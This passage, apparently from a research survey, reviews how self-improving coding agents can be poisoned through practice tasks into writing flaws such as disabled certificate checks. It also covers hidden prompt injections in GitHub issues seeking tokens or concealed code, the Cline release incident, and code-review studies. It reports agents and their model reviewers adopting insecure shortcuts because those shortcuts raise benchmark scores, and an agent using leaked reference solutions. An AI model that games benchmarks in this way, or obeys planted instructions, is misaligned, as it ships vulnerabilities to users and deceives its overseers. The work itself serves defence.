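Roesner and Kohno also checked whether the flaw appeared only in tasks that resembled the practice set. They wrote five larger tasks, such as installing a package or finding a city's coordinates, in which fetching a web address was incidental. The starting agents never wrote the flaw, but the contaminated agents wrote it in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions when the task mentioned HTTPS, the secure web protocol, and in 10 to 15 when only the address indicated HTTPS. The contaminated agents' solutions also did what the task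 asked, so they would have passed an ordinary functional test.

### What further practice removed

Roesner and Kohno tested whether a contaminated agent would lose the habit if it kept revising itself without the poisoned tasks. They took one contaminated agent from each system, gave it more rounds of practice on four different sets of tasks, and then had it solve the neutral tasks again.

| Further practice | Modified DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 |
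|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29/30 flawed | 30/30 flawed | 29/30 flawed |
| The clean version of those tasks | 28/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Tasks made to remove this flaw | 8/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The clean tasks had almost no effect because code passes them as easily without the check as with it, so the agent gained nothing by deleting the tool or instruction.

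The security benchmark largely failed to detect the flaw, which surprised the researchers. They had used CWEval, a published set of tasks that tests whether code is both working and secure, and had added a task on certificates. Like the rest of CWEval, this task did not mention HTTPS or security. The agent solved it without the contaminated tool or instruction about half the time, so the flaw lowered its score only a little. The flaw returned on the neutral tasks, where HTTPS was visible. An agent can therefore score well on a security benchmark and still have a planted flaw if the benchmark's tasks do not trigger it.

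Any solution that turned off the certificate check failed the purpose-made tasks, which were worded much like the poisoned ones. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction entirely. SICA reworded it so that the agent would normally check certificates. All 30 solutions were safe, but part of the old instruction remained. The DGM built a safe tool but kept the flawed one, which it still sometimes chose.

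A defender can write such tasks only after learning what the flaw is. By then, it would be simpler to delete the instruction by hand or return to an earlier version from the DGM's archive. The results are most relevant to a developer who doesn't suspect the flaw and keeps improving the agent as usual, which is unlikely to remove the flaw by chance.

### Vulnerabilities that did not take hold

Roesner and Kohno started with five types of vulnerability but dropped three after preliminary tests on the modified DGM: a missing access check, code that runs a user's input as a program, and incomplete checking of redirected web requests. In some of these tests, the model wrote the flaw even on clean tasks, so poisoning would have added little. In others, it wrote the flaw in its solutions but proposed a safe version when designing a reusable tool.

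The fourth was a backdoor that returned every stored record when a request contained a certain keyword. It succeeded in only one run, on the modified DGM with Qwen3.5-397B, where it appeared in 12 of 30 solutions. A second run with the same system and model produced no backdoors, and neither SICA nor Hyperagents adopted it. The models generally treated the backdoor as a quirk of the practice code but accepted turning off certificate checks as a normal technique.

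After studying what had worked, the researchers tried two more flaws, with one run on each system. One was a failure to verify the signature on a JSON Web Token, which is signed data that websites use to identify a user. Without the check, anyone can forge the data. The flaw appeared in 43 of 48 solutions from the modified DGM, 35 of 48 from Hyperagents and 15 of 48 from SICA. The other was an unsafe way of loading configuration files that can let a malicious file run code. The modified DGM used it in all 30 solutions. Hyperagents used a less dangerous method that was still riskier than necessary in 23 of 30 solutions, and SICA did so in 9 of 30.

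The starting agents did not write either flaw. The three successful vulnerabilities and the changes that repair agents made most readily all involved familiar code that programmers sometimes have a good reason to write.

### How close this comes to Thompson's compiler

As with Thompson's compiler, the flaw comes back without any further action by the attacker. If a developer fixes a function that skips the certificate check, the agent will probably make the same mistake in the next function it writes, because the agent itself has not changed.

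The flaw survives for a much simpler reason than Thompson's did: an agent's new version begins as a copy of an earlier one, so an instruction stays in place until something deletes it. Thompson's compiler had to reinsert the backdoor each time it compiled its own clean source. Unlike his backdoor, the instruction is also a few lines of English or Python in the agent's own files, so anyone who opens the right file can read and remove it.

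That advantage depends on somebody reading the files, and a single DGM run produces 80 versions. Zhang and colleagues warn in the Hyperagents paper that self-modifying systems could change far faster than people can audit them. The researchers log every change and publish the records, which helps later investigations but does not guarantee that anyone reads the records in time.

Thompson could also be sure of his result, whereas an attacker who publishes poisoned tasks does not control which system or model will practise on them, and Roesner and Kohno's results depended heavily on both. Their poisoned sets contained only tasks aimed at the flaw. A few such tasks hidden in a large, ordinary benchmark would be harder to notice, but the researchers have not tested whether they would still work. The researchers know of no production code written by any of the three systems. The closest commercial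 comparison they mention is Claude Code, which writes much of its own next version, with people reviewing the changes.

### Why SICA's reviewers approved the change

SICA already has a safeguard that might have stopped the attack. Before it adopts a change, three copies of a language model, each with different instructions, review it. When that model was Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviews supported turning off the certificate check everywhere. They described this as a way to pass the practice tasks, and their objections were about complexity and testing.

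The agent running Sonnet 4.5 noticed the problem itself. It called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it to cases that needed it. The reviewers responded by asking for simpler guidance, and the unrestricted instruction remained in the final version.

Roesner and Kohno attribute this partly to SICA's instructions, which do not mention security. The reviewers were also judging a change that did raise the score. More reviewers of the same kind would probably not have helped, since they would have had the same goal and the same misleading evidence.

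The researchers then added a reviewer, again using Qwen3.5-397B, and told it to veto any proposal that raised a security problem. In the first round, the reviewer approved the change, reasoning that the check would be off only in the test environment and that the agent would fail there otherwise. Half of the solutions to neutral tasks then contained the flaw. In the next round, the reviewer refused to trade security for a better score and required the agent to try a checked connection first. All later solutions were safe. This was a single trial, but it suggests that a security reviewer can help and that benchmark pressure can also sway it. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the harness enforces regardless of the score.

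### Other defences

A stronger model is not a dependable defence. Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, resisted the attack in the modified DGM but not in the other two systems. Because it was more capable, it also found more of the attacker's material. In preliminary runs, it found hidden tests and reference solutions in the version history of the practice projects, which the developers of Hyperagents had left inside the container by mistake. The reference solutions to the poisoned tasks contained the flaw. Roesner and Kohno removed the history for their experiments and reported the problem to the developers, who confirmed it.

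Every contaminated agent verified token signatures when the function's name referred to authentication or verification. But Hyperagents with Sonnet 4.5 turned off certificate checking even in a function with "secure" in its name.

A scanner that flags disabled certificate checks in a patch should also flag them in the evolved agent's own files. Shao and colleagues similarly propose scanning each new tool before an agent adds it to its collection and having a model check the tool again before reuse, but they did not test this proposal.

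Outside supervision is another possibility. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a separate language model that gives feedback at several stages of an agent's self-revision. This substantially improved safety in two systems without harming their main abilities, though more frequent supervision brought diminishing benefits. The paper dealt with accidental deterioration, and what happened with SICA is a reason for caution about extending the result to an attacker who has arranged for the unsafe choice to score best.

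The attack exploits a weakness that these systems have even without an attacker. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), revising the harness on one set of tasks did not improve average performance on new ones, which suggests that the revisions were mostly shortcuts for the practice set. But *Bad Genius* (2026) describes shortcuts that also work on unseen tasks from the same benchmark, so a developer who holds some tasks back for a final test may still miss them.

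Preventing such shortcuts should therefore make agents both more useful and harder to poison. The DGM's instruction to seek general improvements seems to have had this effect, although its developers did not write it as a security measure. Roesner and Kohno also suggest combining any outside benchmark with the developer's own security tests. Their persistence results show that general tests may not remove a flaw once an agent has adopted it. They did not examine whether an agent that practised on the same tests from the start would avoid the flaw.

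## Attacks found in public: hidden text on GitHub and the Cline release

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers wrote or generated the hostile text themselves. Two surveys published in 2026 instead looked for text that other people had aimed at AI models, one on GitHub and one on the open web. Both found thousands of examples, but few were attacks on coding agents. The GitHub survey describes only one that asked an agent to slip unwanted code into a product. In February 2026, an unauthorised version of the coding agent Cline was released to the public, probably because of a prompt injection attack on an AI agent, though the injected agent did not write the harmful change.

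### Text that the agent receives and the maintainer does not see

People write GitHub issues and comments in Markdown, a plain-text format that GitHub converts into a formatted page. Markdown allows HTML comments, which are part of the raw text but don't appear on the page. Most agents receive the raw text, so a maintainer's agent can read text in an issue that the maintainer doesn't see.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, a November 2026 study by Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware, gives an example from Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. In July 2026 somebody filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys that contain special characters. They included a hidden comment, addressed to the agent that finds duplicate issues for the project, to try to make it expose the project's access token.

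Other ways to hide text include invisible Unicode characters and lettering the same colour as the page. Security researchers often demonstrate the Unicode method, but Nakibly and Babo found little sign of it in practice. They checked the README files of two million popular repositories for four methods of hiding text. Of the 107 repositories with hidden text meant for AI, 105 had it in HTML comments. In issues, pull requests and comments, they looked only for HTML comments. The README results suggest that they missed little hidden text by doing so.

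Most hidden text is harmless. Many projects provide a template for new issues, with guidance in HTML comments that are hidden from view once the issue is submitted. GitHub copies the whole template into every issue, so the hidden guidance seems to come from the person who filed it.

### From 142.7 million items to 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all. They added about 48 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to cover comments and earlier months. They narrowed these down in stages:

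| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments collected | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, apart from routine markers left by bots | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a small language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from the project's template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as text addressed to AI | 2,281 |
| Classed as attacks | 43 |

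The researchers searched for concealed text rather than typical attack phrases. In a trial on one month of data, a phrase search had returned 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or people discussing prompt injection. Searching for concealment also let them find attacks in other languages and unfamiliar wording.

In the last stage, reviewers read all 5,251 remaining items on GitHub and, where necessary, the project's code. They counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make somebody else's agent act against that person's interests. This excluded instructions that developers planted in their own repositories to test their own agents. The reviewers also excluded harmless probes that were clearly marked as security tests, but kept probes that could have sent real secrets to an outside server.

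The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of them (3%). Its input included the title, the hidden text and the repository's name, but not the visible part of the issue or the author's history, which often showed that the text was harmless. Of the rejected items, 830 were not findings. Another 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, which often sound like an attacker's because they are blunt commands. The reviewers also found by hand 11 real attacks that the model had put in a milder category.

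As with the models that judged bug reports, most of the alarms were false because attacks are rare. The 987 wrong labels come to about seven per million items collected, compared with about 0.3 attacks per million. The count of attacks is trustworthy mainly because people checked each one, and a second reviewer independently relabelled a sample that included all 43. But the reviewers could not recover any attacks that the models had discarded earlier.

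Most of the 2,281 confirmed texts had an ordinary purpose. Two thirds (1,519) were messages that projects left for their own agents, for example to claim a task so that another agent would not start it. Another 374 influenced what somebody's AI wrote, often by setting the language of its review comments, and 345 restricted agents, for example with an instruction not to fill in the part of a form meant for a person.

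### What the attackers wanted

Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, usually access tokens or passwords available to the agent. Eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, for instance by getting a triage agent (one that sorts and labels new issues) to mark an issue as already checked. The other 16 tried to get the agent to do some other task. Eleven of those came from one account, which filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories and told any agent that worked on it to promote the account's projects first.

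The attackers often chose their targets carefully. More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's automation files. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

One of the side jobs is the kind of attack the repair experiments simulated. A small game bot for the chat service Discord turns its players' feature requests into GitHub issues, and a coding agent implements them for the owner. In September 2026 a player requested a new command. The resulting issue contained hidden instructions for the agent to make the command also give that player an enormous number of points, and to conceal this from anyone reviewing the code. Nakibly and Babo do not say whether the agent complied.

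An outsider with no access to the code asked an agent to add something the owner did not want, in a file the agent was supposed to edit. The request needed no technical skill, because the owner had already told the agent to build what players asked for. Little was at stake, and the repository had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

This is the only attack that the study describes as an attempt to insert unwanted code. Perhaps attackers prefer secrets, which they can use or sell at once. To profit from a planted vulnerability, they have to wait for somebody to merge and ship it, and then find a victim who runs it.

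It is hard to tell how many of the 43 attacks came from criminals. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several targeted companies that pay for vulnerability reports. Among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time, which suggests that most were not throwaways. Nakibly and Babo count all these cases as attacks because the services can receive real secrets and a project's maintainers cannot tell whether a researcher or a criminal is responsible.

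Projects rarely remove these attacks. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with the hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Seven of the eight deleted attacks had disappeared along with the self-promoting account's own repositories. The eighth was an issue on Microsoft's Wassette, the only project that had removed an attack posted by someone else. An agent that searches old issues for background could still read the hidden text that remains.

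Hidden text for AI is becoming more common, but attacks are not clearly increasing. Confirmed texts per million new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 in June to 15.4 in September, mostly because more projects were leaving messages for their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and the self-promoting account made 11 of those in June.

The messages between agents may create a new weakness. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, so an outsider could approve a flawed patch if the software that reads the marker does not check who wrote it. The researchers did not test whether any project was vulnerable to this, and they saw no attacker copy a marker that a project really used.

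### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on five current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted and could call tools to run commands, read files, add labels or post comments. The tools were fakes that recorded each call without carrying it out.

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small and fast model, followed any of the attacks. It complied with 8 of the 43 (19%), of which four sought secrets and four sought a forged verdict. Developers tend to choose small models for triage because the agent runs on every new issue, so the weakest model tested is also one they are likely to use.

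Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the attack in 22 of the 43 cases by returning no answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 16. This left the real task undone, so an attacker who only wants to stop an agent from working might succeed this way. Opus still refused six of the issues, and Sonnet four, after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

When the researchers removed HTML comments from the issues, no model complied with any attack. A model cannot follow text it never receives, so this result mainly confirms that the visible parts of these issues were harmless by themselves. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent already has such a filter. The filter also deletes the hidden instructions that projects write for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it.

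The replay provides little evidence about planted code. The models had no tool for editing files, and the researchers judged only a single response, whereas a coding agent would normally read the project before changing it. No model complied with the request to the game bot's agent, but an agent with the whole task and a real workspace might have acted differently. The researchers also wrote their own instructions for each agent, which may have been more or less protective than those the attacked projects used.

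### Visible requests were not counted

Nakibly and Babo counted only text that GitHub hides from people. Their figures exclude requests that an attacker writes openly in the title or body of an issue, as well as text in source code, commit messages or the instruction files that agents read.

Attackers who want a flaw in the code have little reason to hide their text. The reports that worked best in the repair experiments openly asked for something plausible, such as relaxing a strict check. Attackers who want a token have more reason to hide their text, since no maintainer would mistake a request for one for a bug report. The census therefore probably undercounts requests for flawed code more than it does attempts at theft.

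Visible attacks would be much harder to count, because a researcher cannot tell from a request's wording alone whether the reporter is lying. The researcher would have to establish the reporter's intent or show that the requested change creates a vulnerability the reporter knew about. The figure of one attack in 3.3 million items is best read as a minimum for hidden attacks, not as an estimate for visible ones.

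### What websites tell AI visitors

Coding agents also read web pages, and there too the surveys found little aimed at code. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches for tutorials and articles that only quoted such phrases. Including results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 injections.

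Nakibly and Babo convert this to about 13 per million pages, close to GitHub's 16 hidden texts per million items. Common Crawl alone gives about 10 per million, which is a better estimate of how common injections are because the researchers used the other two sources to find more of them. Even that average is misleading for any one site, because all 12,075 injections from Common Crawl were on 285 of nearly 25 million hosts.

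Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose, sometimes giving one injection several labels:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Make it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override its instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
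| Extract secrets or the system's instructions | 13 |

No category covers insecure code. The apparent targets were mostly programs that collect web pages for AI companies, along with search engines, customer-support agents and tools that screen job applicants.

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections from Common Crawl, often in technical headers that browsers never display. Contributors to larger platforms, such as people advertising jobs, wrote about 18%. Visitors posting comments and similar material wrote only 220, or 1.8%. Contributions like the one in the certificate example, where an outsider adds text to somebody else's documentation page, were rare among the injections that this survey could find.

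The survey could not have found the most relevant pages, though. A tutorial that recommends turning off certificate checks contains none of the 3,963 phrases and need not mention AI. It could still lead an agent to write code that skips those checks, whether the tutorial's author was malicious or careless.

The researchers also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. Small models followed the injected instruction 8% of the time when the page was reduced to plain text. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for the original HTML, where the markup shows that the instruction was hidden. Part of that difference arose because some models failed to produce a usable answer when the HTML was too long for them. Like the GitHub replay, these tests did not involve writing code.

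Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports similar conclusions from a search of Common Crawl, which found pranks, attempts to rank higher in AI search, and efforts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gives no absolute numbers, so the increase may be from a very small base.

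### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers added an AI agent to their GitHub repository to triage new issues. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and could run commands on the machine that did the project's automated work. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.

In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that Cline's triage agent put the project's releases at risk. The agent's prompt included the title of the GitHub issue it was triaging, so an attacker could write a title that led the agent to run the attacker's code. The agent had few permissions of its own, but its automation shared storage with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. Through that job, an attacker could obtain the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan tested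 the injection on a copy of the repository, not on Cline itself.

He reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, without success. On 9 February he published his findings. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The exposed token stayed active but did not appear on the page Cline used to check its work.

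Cline had a second warning. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have Cline npm credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and the next day Cline replied that it had revoked every exposed token. It had also compared its published releases with the source repository and found no unauthorised ones.

On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory, the only change from the previous release was that installing the package also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the altered one as deprecated at 11:30.

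*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. The number of computers that got OpenClaw is unknown, because automated build systems also download packages and one machine can do so repeatedly. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Cline describes the added software as benign, and the advisory rates the incident as low severity. Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, objects that OpenClaw keeps running in the background with access to a user's files and command line, and that older versions had a serious vulnerability. Both descriptions are fair, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program but nobody who installed Cline had agreed to a second agent on their machine. The attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

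The attacker probably obtained the token by prompt-injecting the triage agent. Khan found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that somebody had already tampered with it. He considered the triage agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker had used it. He also presumes, without proof, that whoever published the altered package exploited the same weakness.

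Even if he is right, the agent's only role was to expose the credentials. A person with a stolen token, not a coding agent, added the harmful line to the package. The repository's source stayed clean, so the tampering happened between source and release, as at SolarWinds. Comparing the package with the repository would have exposed the change.

Tighter limits on the agent would also have helped. A program that labels issues does not need to run arbitrary commands, and Khan advised Cline to remove that ability and to separate the triage job from the release job. Such restrictions do not stop a repair agent from writing a flaw into a file it is allowed to edit.

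Researchers have since demonstrated similar weaknesses in other release systems. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes how the researchers used one to gain control over publishing OpenAI's Codex package. They then disclosed the weakness with OpenAI's agreement.

### Whether an injected agent has shipped a vulnerability

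As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case in which a prompt injection led a coding agent to write a vulnerability that then reached users. Each known incident lacks part of that sequence. The game bot's issue contained a request for concealed code, but there is no evidence that the agent wrote it. An altered version of Cline reached users, but no agent wrote the alteration.

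Two incidents from October 2026 are also different. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found an instruction file in a Downloads folder, written to make Codex install a malicious package. This was a real attempt to manipulate a coding agent, but it threatened the host and contained no request for flawed code. A week later, Cursor's extension marketplace carried a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. In that case the altered product was the coding tool itself, and the report does not attribute the tampering to an injected agent.

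The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. To confirm one, an investigator would need the outsider's text, a record that the agent had read it, the resulting change and a release that contained the change. The outsider can edit the text afterwards, and a developer may not keep a log of what the agent read. Without those records, the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake by the developer whose name is on the commit, so whoever finds it has no particular reason to ask what an agent was reading when it wrote the line. The flaw may also go unreported for a long time, as Log4j's accidental vulnerability did for eight years.

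There are also reasons to think the attack is still uncommon. Theft was the most common aim of the hidden attacks on GitHub, and few of them requested unwanted code. An attacker who steals a publishing token, as somebody did from Cline, can put any code into a release within minutes, without relying on an agent to write a usable flaw and a reviewer to accept it. Planting a vulnerability through an agent makes more sense for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed for a long time. Such an attacker would write a visible, believable request, which none of these surveys was designed to find.

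## What code review catches: the Linux kernel patches of 2020 and later studies

A flaw that an injected agent writes into the source still has to get past the patch's reviewers. Linux kernel developers kept out all three flawed patches that two researchers sent them in 2020. But in two later experiments with about 150 reviewers each, many missed well-known vulnerabilities, especially when they had not been asked to consider security.

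### Three flawed patches for the Linux kernel

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an outsider could get a vulnerability into an open-source project by submitting a patch that also made a useful fix. They called such a patch a hypocrite commit. Wu and Lu (2020) describe their method in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They used a static-analysis tool to find three places in the kernel where only one condition for a vulnerability was missing, and where a patch for a real but minor bug could supply it. They wrote three such patches, each under five lines, and emailed them to the maintainers under a false name. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and send a correct one.

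Corbet (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, counted five patches from two false identities (passage quoted at length in destinyland, *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*). One was an ordinary bug fix that the researchers sent from the wrong account by mistake. Another was meant to introduce a bug, but the researchers made an error and the patch was valid. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because of the bug. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) likewise counts four experimental patches, one of them valid, and none that got past review.

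Wu and Lu wrote that in all three cases the maintainers confirmed they would not go ahead with the incorrect patch. Since the researchers planned to reveal the flaw only after a favourable reply, this suggests that the maintainers had at first been willing to accept the patches. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated and reached a conclusion more favourable to the maintainers. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, the board found that developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch. An ignored patch stays out of the kernel even if nobody noticed its flaw.

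In a comment on *Looking back at the UMN episode*, the reviewer error27 (2021) recalls that he found some bugs in a patch and the researchers then told him he had missed a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. He replied that there was no such error because the memory was still reserved at that point, but the researchers disagreed.

### The withdrawal and the audit

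When Lu announced the paper in November 2020, other researchers objected that the maintainers had been experimented on without their consent. Several of them sent a letter titled *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* to the chairs of the conference that had accepted the paper. Wu and Lu answered that they had studied a process, not people, and that the university's ethics board had agreed. They admitted they had not consulted the board beforehand, and apologised for wasting the maintainers' time.

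The dispute resumed in April 2021, when another developer at the university posted a buggy patch based on the output of an experimental analysis tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, thought this continued the experiment. He banned contributions from the university and proposed 190 patches to undo its earlier work. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper, which they were due to present in May.

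The April patches were poor but honest. The advisory board said on 22 April that they appeared to be in good faith, but in a message a week later Kroah-Hartman still described the university's commits as bad faith. Machek (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, asked whether the kernel developers owed the university an apology too. Experienced maintainers had mistaken ordinary bad code for an attack, even though they could read the patches and knew who had sent them.

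Kernel developers then re-examined the patches they had accepted from the university over the years. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and 47 no longer mattered or fell into other categories. A reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) notes that the report thanks 85 developers for this work.

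The audit is better evidence about review than the experiment was. The experiment used only three patches, and reviewers who let half of all such patches through would still stop all three one time in eight. It also had no agreed way to score a patch that a maintainer rejected for some other reason. The audit covered 435 patches, and 39 of them (9%) had passed the kernel's normal review with faults that nobody had yet corrected. The university's patches may not be typical, since many dealt with problems that rarely occur in use, and a fault is not necessarily a vulnerability. Still, the audit shows that honest mistakes get through one of the most closely watched review processes in open source.

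A planted flaw should get through review about as easily as an accidental one of the same kind. In the comments on LWN's *An update on the UMN affair*, a kernel developer posting as viro asked why malicious intent would make a patch easier to catch than an innocent mistake. A reviewer might infer intent from an account's history, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection works from a trusted developer's account, so the reviewer has only the code to judge by.

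### What reviewers find when nobody mentions security

Controlled experiments measure detection more directly because the researchers know which flaw is in the code and can show the same change to many people.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told participants only that the study was about improving code review. Eighty people received a version with an SQL injection vulnerability. The rest received a version that accepted a number from the user without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug to check whether participants were taking the task seriously.

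Of the 80, 52 found the SQL injection. Only 14 of the other 66 found the missing range check, although checking input before using it prevents both flaws. Participants said they recognised SQL injection because it is common and they had seen it before. The missing range check matches no textbook example, so a reviewer had to work out what a dishonest user might type.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the missing range check, but 60 people still missed the flaw. Eight of those who didn't notice the missing range check said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

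*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether mentioning security from the start helps reviewers find vulnerabilities. The researchers recruited 150 people to review a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. The change had two flaws: it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log if a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a hash function that attackers have long been able to break. One group received no special instructions. A second group was told that the researchers were interested in security problems and received a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the second group's instructions and a security checklist.

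| Flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found when reviewers knew to look for security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%), counting both looks |
| Missing range check (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%), counting both looks |
| Password written to a log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated hash function (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

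*Less is More* describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, and the percentages in the table are easier to interpret. The detection rate roughly tripled for the hash function and rose from almost nothing to just under half for the log.

The checklists made no significant difference. One had 22 questions adapted from OWASP's review guide, and the other had only the seven that applied to this change. Of the 41 reviewers given the short list, 22 missed the logged password, although the list included questions pointing to both flaws. Many reviewers who had received no instructions and missed a flaw said they had been thinking about other things, such as the structure of the code, or did not know enough about security. A few did not see checking security as their job, and one assumed someone else would do a separate security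 assessment.

These results are directly relevant to the attacks on repair agents. The logged password is the kind of flaw that Peng and colleagues most easily led agents to write, and only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers noticed it. That reviewer worked at a bank that warns its staff about logged card numbers. The missing range check resembles the result when an attacker uses a hostile report to get an agent to remove a protection, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. This should be somewhat easier with a real patch, where the reviewer would see the deleted lines.

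The experiments differed from code review in a real project. The participants were volunteers who reviewed unfamiliar code alone, and their only reward was a $5 donation to charity. A maintainer knows the project and may have a colleague who also reads the patch, but the participants had just one short change to read, with no others waiting. In the 2022 experiment they also knew that the code compiled and passed all its tests, which is usually true of a hostile patch by the time a person sees it. Security seems to get little attention in real projects too. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

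### Passwords and keys in agents' pull requests

Unlike the two experiments above, *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) studied code written by agents, in pull requests to real projects. The researchers examined 16,112 file changes from 4,022 pull requests in a public dataset, concentrating on files where a mistake could be especially damaging. They used a language model they had validated to look for security smells, which are signs of insecure practice, and also analysed cases by hand.

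At least one smell appeared in 38.9% of the pull requests. This is not the share with an exploitable flaw, because a smell is weaker evidence than a working exploit and 82.3% of the smells concerned the integrity of the supply chain. The figure also covers only sensitive files, not everything agents write.

The results for leaked credentials are more worrying. Passwords and keys written into the code made up almost all of the most severe smells. People working alongside the agents introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked secrets. Automated and human review together missed 81.1% of them before the code went into the project. A leaked key should be among the easier things to catch, because it is visible on one line and a reviewer can recognize it without knowing the project. A review process that misses four out of five would probably do worse with a plausible change to a permission check.

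Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers who work with agents may be less vigilant. The results fit that explanation, but also a simpler one, that reviewers have always missed many leaked credentials. To distinguish between the two, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without agents.

The amount of code matters too. Participants in the 2022 experiment read 160 lines, and most still missed at least one flaw. An agent can produce far more from a single request. In a recent benchmark of secure coding, tasks that ask an agent to rebuild part of a project correspond to an average of 4,120 lines of existing code, about 26 times what the participants read. In the kernel audit, 85 developers who already knew the code re-examined 435 patches, which gives an idea of how much work careful reading takes.

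### Vulnerabilities with no attacker

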